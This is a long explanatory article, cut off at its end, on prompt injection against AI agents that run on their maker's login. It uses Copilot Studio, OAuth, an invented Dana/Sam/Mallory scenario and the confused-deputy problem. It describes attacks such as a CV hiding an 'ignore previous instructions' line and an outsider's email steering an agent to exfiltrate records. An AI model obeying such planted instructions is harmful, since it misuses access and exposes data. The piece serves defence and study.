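# Prompt injection in AI agents that act with their maker's credentials

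## Agents, connectors and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. A tool is any operation that other software performs on request, such as finding a customer's record or sending an email. Platforms like Microsoft's Copilot Studio let employees who have never written code build an agent from menus and plain-language instructions, then share it with colleagues. The person who builds and configures the agent is its maker, and the people who talk to it are its end users.

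An agent that looks up customers needs access to the customer database, and makers often provide it by letting the agent use their own login. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone gets the model to read text that makes it depart from its instructions. A person who can only send text to such an agent may therefore be able to use the maker's access.

In this invented example, Dana, a sales operations manager, can read and edit all 40,000 records in her company's customer database. She builds an account-lookup agent and shares it with 600 staff. One of them is Sam, a sales representative whose own account can read 150 records. The agent also reads a shared inbox that customers write to. Mallory, an outsider with no account at the company, can do nothing except send email to that inbox.

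### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a database. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, is blunt about this: "The model never runs anything on its own." Some other program has to do the running. On a platform such as Copilot Studio, the platform does it, in a loop:

1. The platform sends the model the maker's instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool, including the arguments that the tool takes.
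2. The model replies with ordinary text for the user or with a tool call, which is a structured request naming one tool and filling in its arguments, such as "get record 4711".
3. If the reply is a tool call, the platform carries out the operation.
4. The platform adds the result to the conversation as text and sends everything back to the model. The loop resumes at step 2 and normally ends when the model produces a final answer.

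The model receives only the tool's description and whatever the tool returns, not the code in between, so the database login can stay hidden in that code. This is good practice, but an attacker who can influence which tool calls the model produces does not need to steal the login to get a customer's record.

What can influence them? Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice of each step as a formula:

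aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, sampled from the output of the language model f. The terms to the right of the bar are the model's input. The user's request is p. Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory, which contains all earlier actions and their results. Mₜ is the agent's memory, which in this scheme includes the maker's standing instructions. Because the trajectory includes these results, if the agent opens an email at step 1, the email's text is part of the input at step 2 and every later step, alongside Dana's instructions and Sam's question.

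A working agent has a few more parts than the formula shows. *Inside Copilot Studio*, in which researchers at the security company BeyondTrust describe how they reverse-engineered the product, lists seven: the model, the creator, the instructions, the tools, an identity with which the agent signs in to other services, the "knowledge" (documents and business data that the agent can consult) and the channels. A channel is a place where users meet the agent, such as Teams, Slack or WhatsApp. The choice of channel determines who can type to the agent, and Dana's choice turns a private tool into one with 600 users.

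### Connectors and access tokens

Dana links her agent to the customer database by picking a connector, a ready-made link between the agent platform and another service, instead of writing the code herself. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* describes connectors as wrappers around APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. Connectors exist for Microsoft products such as SharePoint and Dynamics 365, and for outside services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

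Adding a connector takes a few clicks. Dana opens her agent's Tools page, selects a connector and then selects an operation, such as retrieving a record. If no connection to the service exists yet, she creates one, which for a business system usually means signing in. She can also let the AI fill in an operation's inputs "dynamically", so that the model decides at run time which record to request. Some connectors offer whole groups of operations at once. The group for managing email in Outlook covers reading, drafting and sending messages, so a maker who only wanted the agent to read an inbox can easily let it send messages too. One setting determines whether the connector uses each end user's credentials or the maker's.

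Signing in to a connector usually produces an access token, a stored permit that lets software act for an account without the user handing over a password. The dominant standard for these tokens is OAuth 2.0. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains it with the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. In the older arrangement, the customer gave the printing service her password, which the service had to store and could use to reach everything in her account. She could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other service that relied on it. Under OAuth, she signs in with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request, and that server issues the printing service a token. The token is a string of characters that stands for a specific scope of access and lifetime.

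OAuth names four roles, which fit Dana's case if she signs in for the agent herself. Dana is the *resource owner*, the party able to grant access, because her account opens the records even though the company owns them. The agent platform is the *client*, which makes requests on her behalf. The company's sign-in service is the *authorization server*, which issues the access token, and the customer database is the *resource server*, which accepts it. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. This lets the client keep using her account long after she has closed the browser.

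*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a common kind of token, the bearer token, as one that any party holding it can use in the same way as any other holder. The resource server checks that the token is valid and that it covers the request. If so, the server returns the data. If the request needs more privilege than the token carries, the server refuses with an "insufficient scope" error. Nothing in this exchange identifies the person whose typed question led to the request.

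Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines what that party may do. IEEE's *Authorization*, an explainer from the engineering association, adds that a user who has proved their identity may still be refused. NIST's *authorization*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen definitions, some of which concern officials approving whole computer systems. The relevant definition here is the narrower one of verifying that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. When Sam logs in to the database with his own account, authentication succeeds. If he then asks for a record outside his 150, the authorization check correctly refuses him.

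Several parties stand behind a single agent request: a user asks, the model picks the tool call, the platform holds the token and the database receives the request. An agent can therefore hold a valid token and still lack the authority to make a particular request for a particular person, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They also insist that a model's decision to call a tool is not an authorization decision. The model proposes the call, and something else has to decide whether it is allowed. A maker who writes "only show sales reps their own accounts" into an agent's instructions leaves that decision to the model.

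### Prompt injection

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes prompt injection to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treating the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. In the article's example, a recruiting system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model follows that line as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

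The CV is a case of *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. In *direct* prompt injection, the agent's own user types the instructions. At Dana's company, Sam could try direct injection by typing a message meant to make the agent ignore Dana's rule about sales reps and their own accounts. Mallory cannot type to the agent, but she can send an email and wait for the agent to open it. Email is one of several entry points, and BeyondTrust's list of common ones includes web searches, public websites, uploaded files and tool call responses. Surapani and colleagues observe that an inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

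Sam may ask the agent to do what a customer's email requests, so Siu and colleagues reject definitions that count any instruction found in data as an injection. On their account, an indirect injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give it *and* the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A direct injection occurs when an authorized user's input conflicts with an objective set by higher-ranking instructions, such as the maker's. The same request to delete a file can be routine cleanup in one setting and sabotage in another, so a filter that checks only the wording must either block legitimate requests or let attacks through.

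Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In this attack, a website visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a form field, and the database runs it. The solution is the parameterized query, in which the program passes the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. David C argues that no such solution is available for current language models, because they have no separate channel for commands. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The article concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a conference talk in which Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project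 OWASP, gave the same diagnosis. Fogel added that the stakes rise once a model has tools, because a successful injection then triggers actions and not just a bad answer.

Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that give its role, such as system instructions, user message or tool output. They also train models to obey some roles and treat others only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognize each role from that activity. They then labeled messages from real users as tool output. In four models, the style of the text outweighed its label. The classifiers still put the probability that it was user text at 76 to 88 percent, and the probability that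 it was tool output never exceeded 20 percent.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the measured confusion was higher. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. The internal measurements come from models of modest size, so the largest models may not be confused to the same degree. Crude attacks also no longer work well. In a separate test on six OpenAI models from 2025, plain injections in a web page succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on five of them, and 26 percent on the smallest open one. But a less familiar kind of injection succeeded 56 to 70 percent of the time on all six. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the models had memorized known attacks without learning to track where text comes from.

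They are somewhat more hopeful than David C, since they leave open whether better training or design could give models a boundary that holds. The difference matters little to someone deploying an agent today. It helps if familiar attacks rarely succeed, but Mallory can keep trying with more emails. David C advises planning for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

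### One honest lookup

On most days there is no attack. Sam has a call in ten minutes with Harbour Foods, one of his 150 customer accounts. He opens the agent in the company's chat program, where he is already signed in, and asks when the Harbour Foods contract runs out.

The platform sends the model Dana's instructions, the tool descriptions and Sam's question. The model replies with a tool call to search for customers named Harbour Foods. The platform runs the search through the connector, which returns a line of text with the record number 4711. The model uses that number in a second tool call, "get record 4711". The platform attaches an access token and passes the request to the customer database. The database checks that the token is valid and that the account behind it may read record 4711, then returns the record, which contains a contact name, a phone number, some notes and a contract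 end date of March 31. The platform adds the whole record to the conversation, and the model writes Sam a one-sentence answer with the date.

The answer is correct, and Sam was entitled to it. But it depended on two sign-ins, because Sam signed in to the chat program and someone signed in to the customer database to obtain the token. If the token belongs to Sam's account, the database checked the request against the 150 records he may read, or against all 40,000 if it belongs to Dana's. Record 4711 is in both sets, so Sam would have received the same answer either way and could not tell from it whose permission the database had checked.

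## What it means for an agent to run under its maker's identity

If the token in that lookup came from Dana's account, her agent has an *embedded identity*. This is a login stored inside the agent, and the platform uses it for tool calls no matter who is using the agent. Microsoft calls an embedded identity that the maker sets up *maker-provided credentials*, or sometimes *author authentication*. Two people with different permissions can test for an embedded identity by asking the agent for the same record. If the database receives the same login both times, the identity is embedded.

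### From one sign-in to a shared login

In Copilot Studio the arrangement takes four steps:

1. Dana adds the "get record" operation to her agent. The platform asks for a connection to the customer database, and she signs in once with her own account.
2. The platform stores that sign-in as a connection.
3. In the tool's settings, under "Credentials to use", Dana selects "Maker-provided credentials". She then publishes the agent and shares it with 600 staff.
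4. Sam asks a question and the model produces a tool call. The platform sends the call to the database with Dana's login. It does the same for every later call by any user, until the login expires or someone revokes it.

For step 3, Microsoft first tells the maker to put the agent on a channel where users sign in. The sign-in controls who can talk to the agent, but it doesn't affect which records the database returns, because the database receives only Dana's login. In its guidance for administrators, Microsoft warns that end users may therefore obtain data or take actions that only the maker's account permits.

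Through the agent, Sam can do only what Dana's permissions and the agent's tools both allow. If Dana added only "get record", the database will return any of the 40,000 records that Sam gets the agent to request, but he cannot edit them. If she also added "update record", he may be able to change them.

Dana could have given her agent access in other ways:

| Arrangement | Login that the database receives | Records within reach when Sam asks |
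|---|---|---|
| Maker-provided credentials | Dana's | All 40,000 |
| End-user credentials | Sam's | Sam's 150 |
| Service account | An account created for the agent | Whatever an administrator granted that account |
| Secret pasted into the agent's text | The account that the secret belongs to | Whatever that account can read |

With end-user credentials, Sam has to sign in to the database the first time the agent needs a record, unless he already has a session the agent can use. The agent cannot read any record that Sam is not allowed to read.

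A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. It can also be an embedded identity, if the agent uses it for everyone. But an administrator can give a service account access to only the records the agent needs, whereas Dana's account has every permission she has been given in her job.

A pasted secret is riskier than a stored connection because people can copy it. Microsoft describes makers who paste a key or token into an agent's actions while debugging and leave it there after publishing. Anyone who can view the agent's definition can read the secret and use it without going through the agent.

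### The same problem in low-code apps

Before AI agents, embedded identities were already common on low-code platforms, which let employees build business apps by dragging and dropping ready-made parts. Bargury (2022), in *Credential Sharing as a Service*, traced them to a gap in how services used OAuth. Many services let an app act for a signed-in user but did not give the app its own identity. An app that had to work when nobody was signed in got around this by logging in once as a user, recording the token and reusing it. Short-lived tokens should prevent this, but according to Bargury, most services issued tokens valid for 12 months.

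In a low-code app, the recorded login usually belonged to the maker. Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, saw this as a deliberate way to let makers avoid waiting for permissions by giving the app their own access. New employees often waited more than a month for all the permissions they needed, and a new app needed its own approvals. Platforms also let makers share a stored connection with a colleague or the whole organization, sometimes by ticking a single box. Bargury compared this to sharing a password.

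*Watch Out for User Impersonation in Low-Code/No-Code Apps* (Bargury, 2022) describes a case at a multinational consumer business, with some details changed. Jane, who worked in customer care, built an app that showed colleagues a customer's support history and latest purchases. They had no access to the customer database, so she embedded her own logged-in session in the app. She added a rule that limited each user to the cases assigned to them. Within a month, hundreds of employees were using the app.

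Then the company's security team received an alert. Someone seemed to be copying the entire customer database from many network addresses, always under Jane's name. Amy, the analyst on the case, contacted Jane, who wondered whether someone had stolen her password. They and their colleagues traced the queries to the app and took it offline. Jane rebuilt it so that each query used the login of the person asking.

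Two weeks later the alert returned, and the queries were again under Jane's name. When Jane first shared the app, the platform had also shared its database connection. Several users had found the connection and were using it to query the database directly, which bypassed her rule about assigned cases and gave them every customer's data. They thought the platform was meant to work that way. The incident ended when the company deleted the connection.

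The second alert matters because colleagues keep any connection already shared with them, even after the maker switches an agent like Dana's to end-user credentials. Microsoft's platform still lets makers share connections, so a maker who switches should also check who has access to the old connection.

### Whose name appears in the log

OWASP describes the same arrangement under the title "Account Impersonation". In an example from OWASP's *LCNC-SEC-01*, a developer builds a simple app for viewing database records and embeds their own login in it. A malicious user then views, changes or deletes records they should not have access to. Every query appears in the database log as the developer's.

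If Sam and 50 colleagues each look up one customer on Monday morning, the customer database records 51 lookups by Dana. Someone reading those entries can't tell Sam from his colleagues, or the agent from Dana working at her own desk. As a result, ordinary use of Jane's app looked like theft, and a real thief using such an app would be hard to spot. The maker is the person most likely to face questions, but may have done nothing that day.

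The agent platform may have the missing information, since Sam signed in to the chat and typed his question there. An investigator could match the time of his message to that of the database query. But the two records are in different systems, and someone must have turned on logging in both. In TechNadu's interview *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of BeyondTrust said that organizations do not consistently turn on auditing at the data layer. Even a complete match would wrongly point to Sam if one of Mallory's emails caused the query while he was using the agent.

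OWASP recommends keeping an audit trail that identifies the person behind each action on a shared connection. It also recommends dedicated accounts for apps, which would at least separate Dana's own queries from her agent's. Running an app under each user's identity instead protects the maker's access from users, but it requires users to trust the maker. OWASP warns that a dishonest developer can share such an app with an administrator and have it quietly use the administrator's login to raise the developer's own permissions.

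### What language models added

Jane's rule about assigned cases held as long as people reached the database through her app, because program code enforced it. A user could choose a customer, but Jane had determined which queries the app would send to the database. In an agent, the model chooses the queries while the agent runs. The maker supplies descriptions that, in Microsoft's words, inform the AI "when and how to invoke the tool". If the same rule were written into Dana's instructions, no program code would enforce it.

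Language models can also let people who never open the app influence how it uses its maker's login. In an app like Jane's, an employee read customers' messages, so an outsider could do nothing with the embedded login. Dana's agent reads Mallory's emails itself, so Mallory may be able to influence how it uses Dana's login.

It is also harder to limit the login to the access the job needs. Aembit, which has a commercial interest because it sells access controls for agents, argues in Security Boulevard's *Aembit Now Secures Microsoft Copilot Studio Agents* (2026) that nobody can predict an agent's access pattern well enough to limit a fixed credential tightly, because the agent works out its tool calls from each request. On this argument, the credential will either be broad enough to create unnecessary risk or so narrow that tasks fail. The argument is weaker for agents with a single fixed task.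 Copilot Studio lets makers set some inputs by hand, so an agent that only reports the opening hours of one office needs very little access. But Dana cannot fix the record number in advance, because her agent has to look up different customers.

### Why makers choose it

Makers sometimes choose maker-provided credentials just to get past an error. The blogger behind It Ain't Boring repeatedly tried to get a tool working under end-user credentials, but the agent kept asking for the connection to be verified even though it showed as active. After the blogger switched to maker-provided credentials, "it just worked". A choice like this, made during testing, can easily remain in the published agent. Some software suppliers also suggest using maker-provided credentials. Optrix's *Copilot Studio MCP Integration*, a setup guide for connecting an agent to the company's software, says makers might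 want to choose them so that the keys entered during setup serve every user.

In other cases the maker wants to share access that colleagues lack. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, Duffy (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum how to stop an agent from requesting each user's own connection to ServiceNow, a system companies use to manage support requests. Duffy's teammates had no connection and were not going to get one, but Duffy had read-only access and considered that sufficient for everyone. A coworker found the solution, which was to select maker-provided credentials. This may have been sensible if the whole team was entitled to see the data. Although read-only access would prevent the agent from changing anything, a teammate could still see a record meant only for Duffy.

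Licences create the same temptation on other platforms. Obsidian Security's product page *Confused Deputy*, named after the security term for a program tricked into misusing its authority, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that a Salesforce administrator builds on their own login. A business analyst with no Salesforce licence asks the agent a question and receives customer data that the analyst has no right to see. Obsidian, which sells software that detects this problem, says it is most common in Copilot Studio, Salesforce's agent builder Agentforce and the workflow platform n8n.

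Technical limits can also prevent an agent from using its user's credentials. Microsoft lists Teams, SharePoint and custom websites as channels where users can sign in to an agent's tools, but marks mobile apps as unsupported. An agent that starts on a schedule at 6 a.m. has no user to sign in. Microsoft warns that such agents fail if an administrator blocks maker-provided credentials.

Microsoft recommends author authentication for some agents, such as one that finds the support team's phone number for a postal code or one that fetches a weather forecast. Anyone who asks may have the answer, so it makes little difference whose login retrieves it. For data that only certain people may see, Microsoft recommends user authentication. This applies to Dana's customer records, since the company has limited Sam to 150 of them.

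### Which setting is the default?

Sources differ on whose credentials an agent uses if its maker leaves the settings unchanged. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent by default asks users for their own credentials when it calls a connector. Microsoft gives the same default for flows, which are automated sequences of steps that an agent can start. If a maker changes the setting to maker-provided credentials, an automatic security scan displays a warning before publication. An older Microsoft page, *Use Power Platform connectors (preview) in Copilot Studio*, written when the product still called agents "copilots", also gave end-user credentials as the default.

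Security researchers at BeyondTrust, however, wrote that Copilot Studio "often selects maker-provided credentials as the default" when a maker sets up a tool. In the TechNadu interview, Maxwell-Stewart called maker credentials the default without qualification.

Microsoft has given differing accounts of whose credentials an agent's tools use by default. In February 2026 its security researchers wrote that makers might leave author authentication on because it is the default for "certain tools". What appears to be an earlier version of that post credits only two researchers from Microsoft's Defender security team and includes nothing more about the default. Another version also credits the Copilot Studio team and adds a paragraph stating that tools use end-user credentials by default. Neither version names the tools that default to author authentication.

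Part of the disagreement may arise because the promise in Microsoft's documentation covers connectors and flows, while Copilot Studio agents can also use other kinds of tools. The product may also have changed. Duffy wrote in January 2026 that, a few weeks earlier, Copilot Studio had warned that publishing would use the maker's credentials. By January the option seemed to have disappeared, and teammates had to supply their own credentials. This is one maker's recollection, but it is consistent with a change of default for at least some tools.

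More recent documentation moves further toward individual sign-in. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) reviewed Microsoft's pages for a newer version of the software that runs its agents. According to those pages, each connection is tied to an individual user, which Microsoft acknowledges makes agents with outside connections "challenging" to share. One workaround Gomez lists is a connection under a shared identity that belongs to no particular user.

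This evidence suggests that a new connector tool now starts with end-user credentials, while some other or older tools may not. A company therefore cannot rely on the current default to tell how its existing agents behave, and has to check each tool. Gomez did this by exporting the definitions of several demonstration agents, where the setting "mode: Invoker" showed that calls ran under the signed-in user's connection.

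The default also matters less than the argument about it suggests. It protects makers who never open the settings, and the warning may stop a few who change them by accident. But Duffy remembered the warning well and had answered yes because the aim was to share the login. The scan's question goes to the maker, who wants the agent to work, and the person responsible for the data may never learn of it.

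### What widens the exposure

An embedded identity that only its maker uses gives nobody else any access through the chat. The risk grows with the number of people who can reach the agent, the operations it can perform and the time it stays in service. Microsoft's February 2026 post lists ten common misconfigurations, most of which affect one of these:

- sharing an agent with the whole organization or other broad groups
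- letting people use an agent without signing in
- sending web requests directly, which can bypass the controls built into connectors
- letting the model decide where emails go
- leaving unused agents, actions and connections in place
- author authentication
- secrets pasted into the agent
- poorly maintained tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software
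- agents without instructions
- orphaned agents, whose owner has left or no longer has an active account

Microsoft says that it sees all ten in practice but does not say how often.

When a maker shares an agent that runs under their identity, everyone who can use the agent can use the maker's access through it. BeyondTrust gives the example of a Slack bot that answers questions about tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. If the bot uses its maker's Jira login and every Slack user can talk to it, guest subcontractors can ask about tickets too, even though the company has deliberately limited them to a few chat channels. Copilot Studio doesn't share a new agent with anyone by default, and the security scan warns makers who share one with the entire organization. Microsoft also lets administrators limit how many people makers can share an agent with.

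Without a sign-in requirement, anyone who has the link can use the agent. Microsoft's post gives the example of a help desk agent that a member of the support team connects to a company database through an MCP tool. The team member decides that the agent does not need authentication because it is "only" for internal use. According to Microsoft, this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems. The company's security team might never hear of it, because creating it does not necessarily trigger an alert or a review.

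If Dana's agent can both read customer records and send email, Mallory could hide an instruction in an email to try to make the agent send those records outside the company. Dana's login determines which records the agent can read. Microsoft advises makers to restrict messages to approved domains or fixed recipients.

Forgotten agents are a less visible risk. Suppose Dana builds a second agent for a sales campaign and forgets it when the campaign ends. People can still call the agent if it is still published, and an old action with her login attached may still carry out privileged operations. Microsoft provides searches for published agents with no activity for 30 days and for dormant connections that rely on author authentication.

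The agent may also keep running after Dana leaves the company. Microsoft warns that orphaned agents can continue to run and access data with nobody responsible for them. Disabling Dana's main company account may not be enough, because an outside service such as Salesforce can have its own account for her and its own stored token. If the company closes every account, the agent may stop working for the 600 people who depend on it. The same thing happened to Jane's colleagues when the security team took her app offline.

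In July 2026, a roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) described a control, then in development, that would detect agents relying on maker credentials and prevent makers from sharing them. A notice on itelio's website gave July 24 as the public preview date and said the control would also apply while makers design and publish agents. Unlike the existing scan, the control would not depend on the maker heeding a warning.

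## The confused deputy, and when an agent is one

If Sam can get Dana's agent to fetch a customer record that isn't among his 150, the agent is a *confused deputy*, a program that has more authority than the party directing it and uses that authority on the party's behalf. The term is older than AI agents and comes from a case in which a compiler destroyed a company's billing records.

### Hardy's compiler

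Norm Hardy published the story in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 and called it "nearly true", with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. They could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

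Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT. That file was in SYSX, the compiler's directory. To let the compiler write there, the engineers gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory. SYSX also contained BILL, the billing file.

A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing information.

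Hardy could not find the mistake in the compiler's code, which was supposed to write to whatever file the customer named. The compiler could have refused names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A check for the name BILL would have protected only one of several sensitive files.

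The code was correct when the programmers wrote it. In Hardy's view, it became wrong when the engineers added the license, even though they did not change the part that wrote debugging output. To notice the danger, they would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who had started it and its license. It needed the license for the statistics and should have used the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it meant. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could then ask for the debugging file on the customer's authority, and a request for BILL would fail. But some programs needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

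### Permissions that travel with names

Hardy saw a design flaw in using one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write to and another to authorize the writing. A *capability* combines them in a single reference that identifies a thing and authorizes its holder to use it.

In a capability system, the compiler uses its own capability for STAT to write the statistics, and the customer supplies a separate capability for the debugging output. A customer who may not write to BILL has no capability for it, and so can't send the output there by typing its name. The operating system no longer has to work out whose authority the compiler is using. In the university lecture *Object Capabilities*, Heiser (2025) replays the attack with a modern compiler. A user names the compiler's log file as the output file, and the attempt to open it fails.

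Most business systems instead use access control lists, which record who may do what. When a request arrives, the system looks up its sender. Close (2009) argued in *ACLs Don't* that this method cannot make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because it loses necessary information as messages pass from one party to the next. This happens with Dana's agent, whose requests to the database contain nothing about Sam.

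Dana's access token is not a true capability, although any program that holds it can use it. The token doesn't identify a record; the agent supplies the record number separately, and the token is valid for all 40,000 records. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) makes a related argument about bearer tokens, that a program holding several sources of authority can apply any of them to a request, regardless of who caused it. It adds that even a true capability loses its protection if a program stores it and later uses it for an unrelated request.

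Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack, a limit that matters for language models. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this in 2016 in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which also gave what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. Capabilities stop the compiler attack, in which the adversary explicitly tells the deputy what to write to. In other attacks, the adversary designates the target implicitly, by influencing what the deputy does with capabilities it already holds. Capabilities could rule those out only under restrictions that made the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes.

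An email that persuades a model to use one of its own tools resembles the implicit kind. Agent developers also have little practical experience with capabilities. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in their review that used capabilities from end to end, and no work on combining them with tasks described in natural language.

### A formal condition for agents

Siu and colleagues define the confused deputy for AI agents with two conditions on a permission list R, in which a pair (x, y) means that x may access y:

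(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for a signed-in user who has no permission for it, but the agent does. For example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also performs administrative tasks.

Suppose record 9120 belongs to Northgate Dairy, a customer that another sales representative looks after. Sam isn't allowed to read it, but the agent is, because it uses Dana's login. The agent meets the condition if it fetches this record for Sam, but not if it fetches record 4711, the Harbour Foods record that Sam is allowed to read himself. So the same agent can be a confused deputy in one tool call and not in the next. The target has to be the individual record, because Sam has permission to use the database as a whole.

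Siu and colleagues attribute the failure to an agent that does not recognize that it should act with the user's permissions. This describes Hardy's compiler better than Dana's agent. The compiler could have used the customer's authority but used its own. Dana's agent runs on maker-provided credentials and never receives Sam's database permissions, so even if it fully understood the problem, it could only refuse.

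In Miller's mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), Alan Karp defines a confused deputy more plainly, as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". Dana's agent fits this definition too. Karp complains that people often mistake the problem for a lack of least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs. If Dana's login gave access to 10,000 records instead of 40,000, there would be less to steal, but the agent could still fetch any of those 10,000 for Sam, including ones he isn't allowed to read.

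### The argument, premise by premise

The case against Dana's agent rests on five premises:

1. The agent holds authority that the requester lacks.
2. The requester's text selects the tool call.
3. The database checks only the credential it receives.
4. Nothing between the model and the database checks the requester.
5. The model cannot reliably refuse.

If all five are true, a requester can obtain records they have no permission to read. The argument doesn't show how often this happens.

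Dana could argue that Sam does have authority, because she built the agent so that colleagues could look up customers and gave them permission to do so by sharing it. This is sometimes right, as it may have been for Duffy's team.

It is less convincing for the customer records, because the company, not Dana, decides who may read them. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers it safe for one person to pass authority to another only if the grant is explicit, limited, recorded and within what the giver may grant. Dana shared the agent, which shows that Sam may use it, but not that he may read record 9120. If she also told the agent to show sales representatives only their own accounts, she evidently did not intend him to read that record. She certainly did not mean to share anything with Mallory.

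The premise that the requester's text selects the tool call fits Sam better than Mallory. A lookup agent has to turn the customer name in Sam's question into a record number, so his question identifies the record almost as directly as the file name from Tymshare's customer identified BILL. Sam also has more influence than that customer did, because his text can affect which operations the agent performs and in what order. However, the operating system received exactly the file name the customer typed, whereas the model may misread Sam's words or refuse. Makers can also fix a tool's inputs in advance, which may leave the requester nothing to select. Mallory's email has no effect unless the agent opens it and the model follows it.

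Some databases can filter records by end user, provided that the program making the request identifies that user. But a request made with maker-provided credentials identifies only Dana. Surapani and colleagues describe a case with two agents. A user asks the first agent to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one of the messages contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, which makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can identify the program that called it but can't detect that an email caused the call. The database premise therefore holds unless someone changes what the request contains.

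The platform is in a better position than the database to check the requester, because it knows that Sam has signed in to the chat and it handles every tool call before the database does. It could check each call against the signed-in user, but agent software often does not by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three restrict which tools or operations the model can use. None checks whether the values in a call are permitted.

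Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the consequence in LangChain with a simulated merchant. The model output a request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. Checking the arguments' format could not have prevented this, because the attacker's account number was well-formed.

The audit did not include Copilot Studio, but Microsoft warns that end users may obtain data that only the maker's account can access, which implies that the platform does not normally make this comparison either. The premise describes a common default, and it no longer holds if a company adds a check on each call.

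That leaves the model, which Dana can instruct to show sales representatives only their own accounts. Good models follow most instructions. Mellafe Zuvic summarizes a test of 27 models in which the attacker presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 19 percent for the 15 flagship models, one of which never attempted it. Dana could reasonably argue that a strong model with a clear rule would refuse almost every time.

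But to apply her rule, the model also has to know who is asking and who is responsible for the customer. If the platform does not supply Sam's identity, or the record does not name the responsible representative, the model has to rely on what Sam says. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which discusses agents that pass requests to one another, adds that developers generally do not train models to question a requester's authority.

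Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no fixed rule can guarantee the right decision if its only input is what the model reads. Suppose a document asks the agent to send the Harbour Foods record to a certain address. Dana wrote the document in one run, and Mallory wrote exactly the same words in another. Everything else the model reads is also identical, so nothing in the text shows who wrote the document. A rule without randomness has to give the same answer both times, so it either allows Mallory's request or refuses Dana's.

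The platform could add the author's name, but this would help only if the platform recorded authorship accurately and the model used the name. Ye and colleagues' test of role tags is a discouraging precedent, since a text's style influenced the models' internal activity more than its tag did.

The proof assumes the worst possible model behavior, so it doesn't show how often a real model would get this wrong. It supports only a modest form of the premise, which is that the model may refuse most improper requests but nobody can count on it to refuse them all. That is enough here, because 600 people can type to Dana's agent and anyone can email its inbox. Researchers have also bypassed such instructions in working agents.

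### Four cases

In the first case, Sam takes a call from Northgate Dairy because a colleague is ill. He asks the agent when the contract runs out, unaware that he isn't allowed to read record 9120. The agent fetches the record with Dana's login and answers.

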